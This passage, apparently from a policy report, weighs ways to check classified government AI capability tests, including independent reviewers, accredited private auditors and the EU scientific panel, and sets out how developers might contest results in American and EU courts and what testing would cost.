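That would also make the review less useful technically. Suppose 75 of the invented test's 500 questions are faulty and the agency finds 80% of them, leaving 15. A reviewer who also finds 80%, and whose blind spots are unrelated to the agency's, would leave three. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the agency would find none of the 15. The NSA should therefore probably not choose its own reviewer, and the centre it sponsors should not be the reviewer.

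Letting one body do both jobs is also defensible. The Federal Reserve designs its stress test and applies it to banks, and many other American regulators write rules and enforce them. A regulator that sees how its standard works in practice can also fix it sooner. But the NSA is far more secretive than the Fed, so it needs an outside assessor more than most regulators do.

The Federation accepts that an assessor would add time and expense, but it doesn't estimate how much. It considers both manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Its model is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which companies have long criticised as slow and expensive.

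The delay would depend on what the assessor checks. It could review the questions, scoring rule and threshold once for each version of the test, before any model takes it, without delaying a release. Checking every model's result would be harder, because early access under the order lasts at most 30 days. A second team that needed ten working days would use up nearly half of that.

A cheaper plan would be to recheck only results close to the threshold, results that a developer disputes, and a few others picked at random. If each recheck cost $500,000, which was the earlier guess for the cost of a deep evaluation, four a year would cost $2 million. That seems worth paying if it prevents even one serious mistake.

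### Private auditors and the EU's scientific panel

Private auditors would be more independent of the government, but competition for customers could make them lenient, as it could the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Bullock sees the same problem in Illinois's frontier law, under which AI companies pay their own auditors and only the possibility of a later lawsuit discourages them from hiring a lenient one.

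Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate non-profit would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American oversight board supervises the accountants of listed companies. These rules could also cover government contractors such as Scale.

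*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Later, a developer would choose one accredited verifier for each kind of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. This should discourage leniency, since a lenient verifier would risk an embarrassing disagreement with the one the government assigned. The government would still do some examinations itself to check the quality of the verifiers' work.

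Unlike the Federation, ARI would let the government both set the standards and make the binding decisions. Its main checks on officials are public standards and, in emergencies, the courts. These checks could work for an ordinary regulator but would be hard to apply to a classified test.

The EU has a different kind of check, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts appointed by the Commission. The experts must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. They can alert the Commission to a dangerous model it has overlooked, but the Commission doesn't have to agree, and the panel doesn't hear developers' appeals. The panel also helps to develop benchmarks and advises on which models belong in the regulated category, so it would partly be checking its own work on those subjects.

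### How a developer could contest a result

A developer needs to know what a result was to contest it. Senator Budd's letter notes that, under the American order, the NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why.

Going to court would be difficult because the order creates no enforceable rights. But it can't take away rights that come from a statute or the Constitution, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond the agency's legal powers.

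Courts normally review only final decisions with legal consequences. "Covered" status imposes no formal obligations on a developer, so a judge might conclude that there is nothing to review. If officials use the status to informally delay a model's release, the developer may still struggle to get a court to review the delay.

Secrecy makes it harder, but not impossible, to challenge the government in court. The President ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms on security grounds. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. If the government ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could use this ruling to demand the unclassified part of its results. The ruling would help much less if the evidence consisted of classified questions and scores.

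Anthropic would have faced an extra obstacle in the Fable 5 case because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. The textile maker Changji Esquel made that argument against another export restriction, and an appeals court rejected it in 2022.

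Anthropic has had more success against the Pentagon. Defense One reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The case shows that courts will sometimes intervene in a national security dispute with an AI company. But the designation followed a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, so the case is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a benchmark score.

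ARI proposes a faster procedure for emergencies. An order to stop a dangerous model would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the case. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to Fable 5, the department would have had to go to court by 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June. It could probably have met the deadline, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence.

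In the EU, a developer can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU judges can also change the amount of a fine imposed under the AI Act. They are more cautious about complex technical judgements, where they mainly look for obvious errors, poor reasoning and unfair procedure. A developer would therefore have a better chance of winning if the Commission had ignored its evidence than if the developer merely preferred another benchmark.

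Two cases under the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users, suggest how courts might review the choice of a benchmark. Zalando, an online shop, argued that the Commission had counted its users wrongly, and lost in September 2025. The court accepted the Commission's higher count partly because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen products from outside sellers. A week later, Meta and TikTok won a case about supervisory fees because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. An AI developer might similarly defeat a benchmark because of how the Commission adopted it, even if the questions were good.

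But Zalando waited more than two years for its judgment, which is longer than many benchmarks last, and the Commission's decision normally applies in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. A quick technical appeal would be more useful in most cases. Brundage and colleagues want companies to get a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For the invented cyber test, a developer could get 48 hours to point out a broken test harness or the wrong model version, and an outside team could then rerun the affected part. The developer wouldn't have to see the secret questions, because cleared reviewers could check any questions that its model seemed to fail for suspicious reasons.

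### Money and computing power

CAISI's $10 million a year has to cover its own tests, which leaves little money for checking another agency's. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year, according to Bullock. It would also move the centre out of NIST and let it make rules for private auditors. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and a larger, more powerful centre would itself need outside review.

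The NSA doesn't publish what it spends on testing AI models. The Next Web reports that the White House approved a secret emergency request for $9 billion to help spy agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, get advanced chips for running AI on top-secret networks. That is 900 times CAISI's annual budget, but it is the amount requested, not the amount spent. It also isn't a testing budget, since several agencies would share it and much of the computing power would presumably go to their everyday intelligence work.

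The same report says that a chip shortage had kept spy agencies from fully installing or testing the newest AI tools. If that shortage also affects the classified benchmarking, testers may have to give each model fewer attempts or less time per question. The model's scores would then be too low, and without outside review, officials could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.
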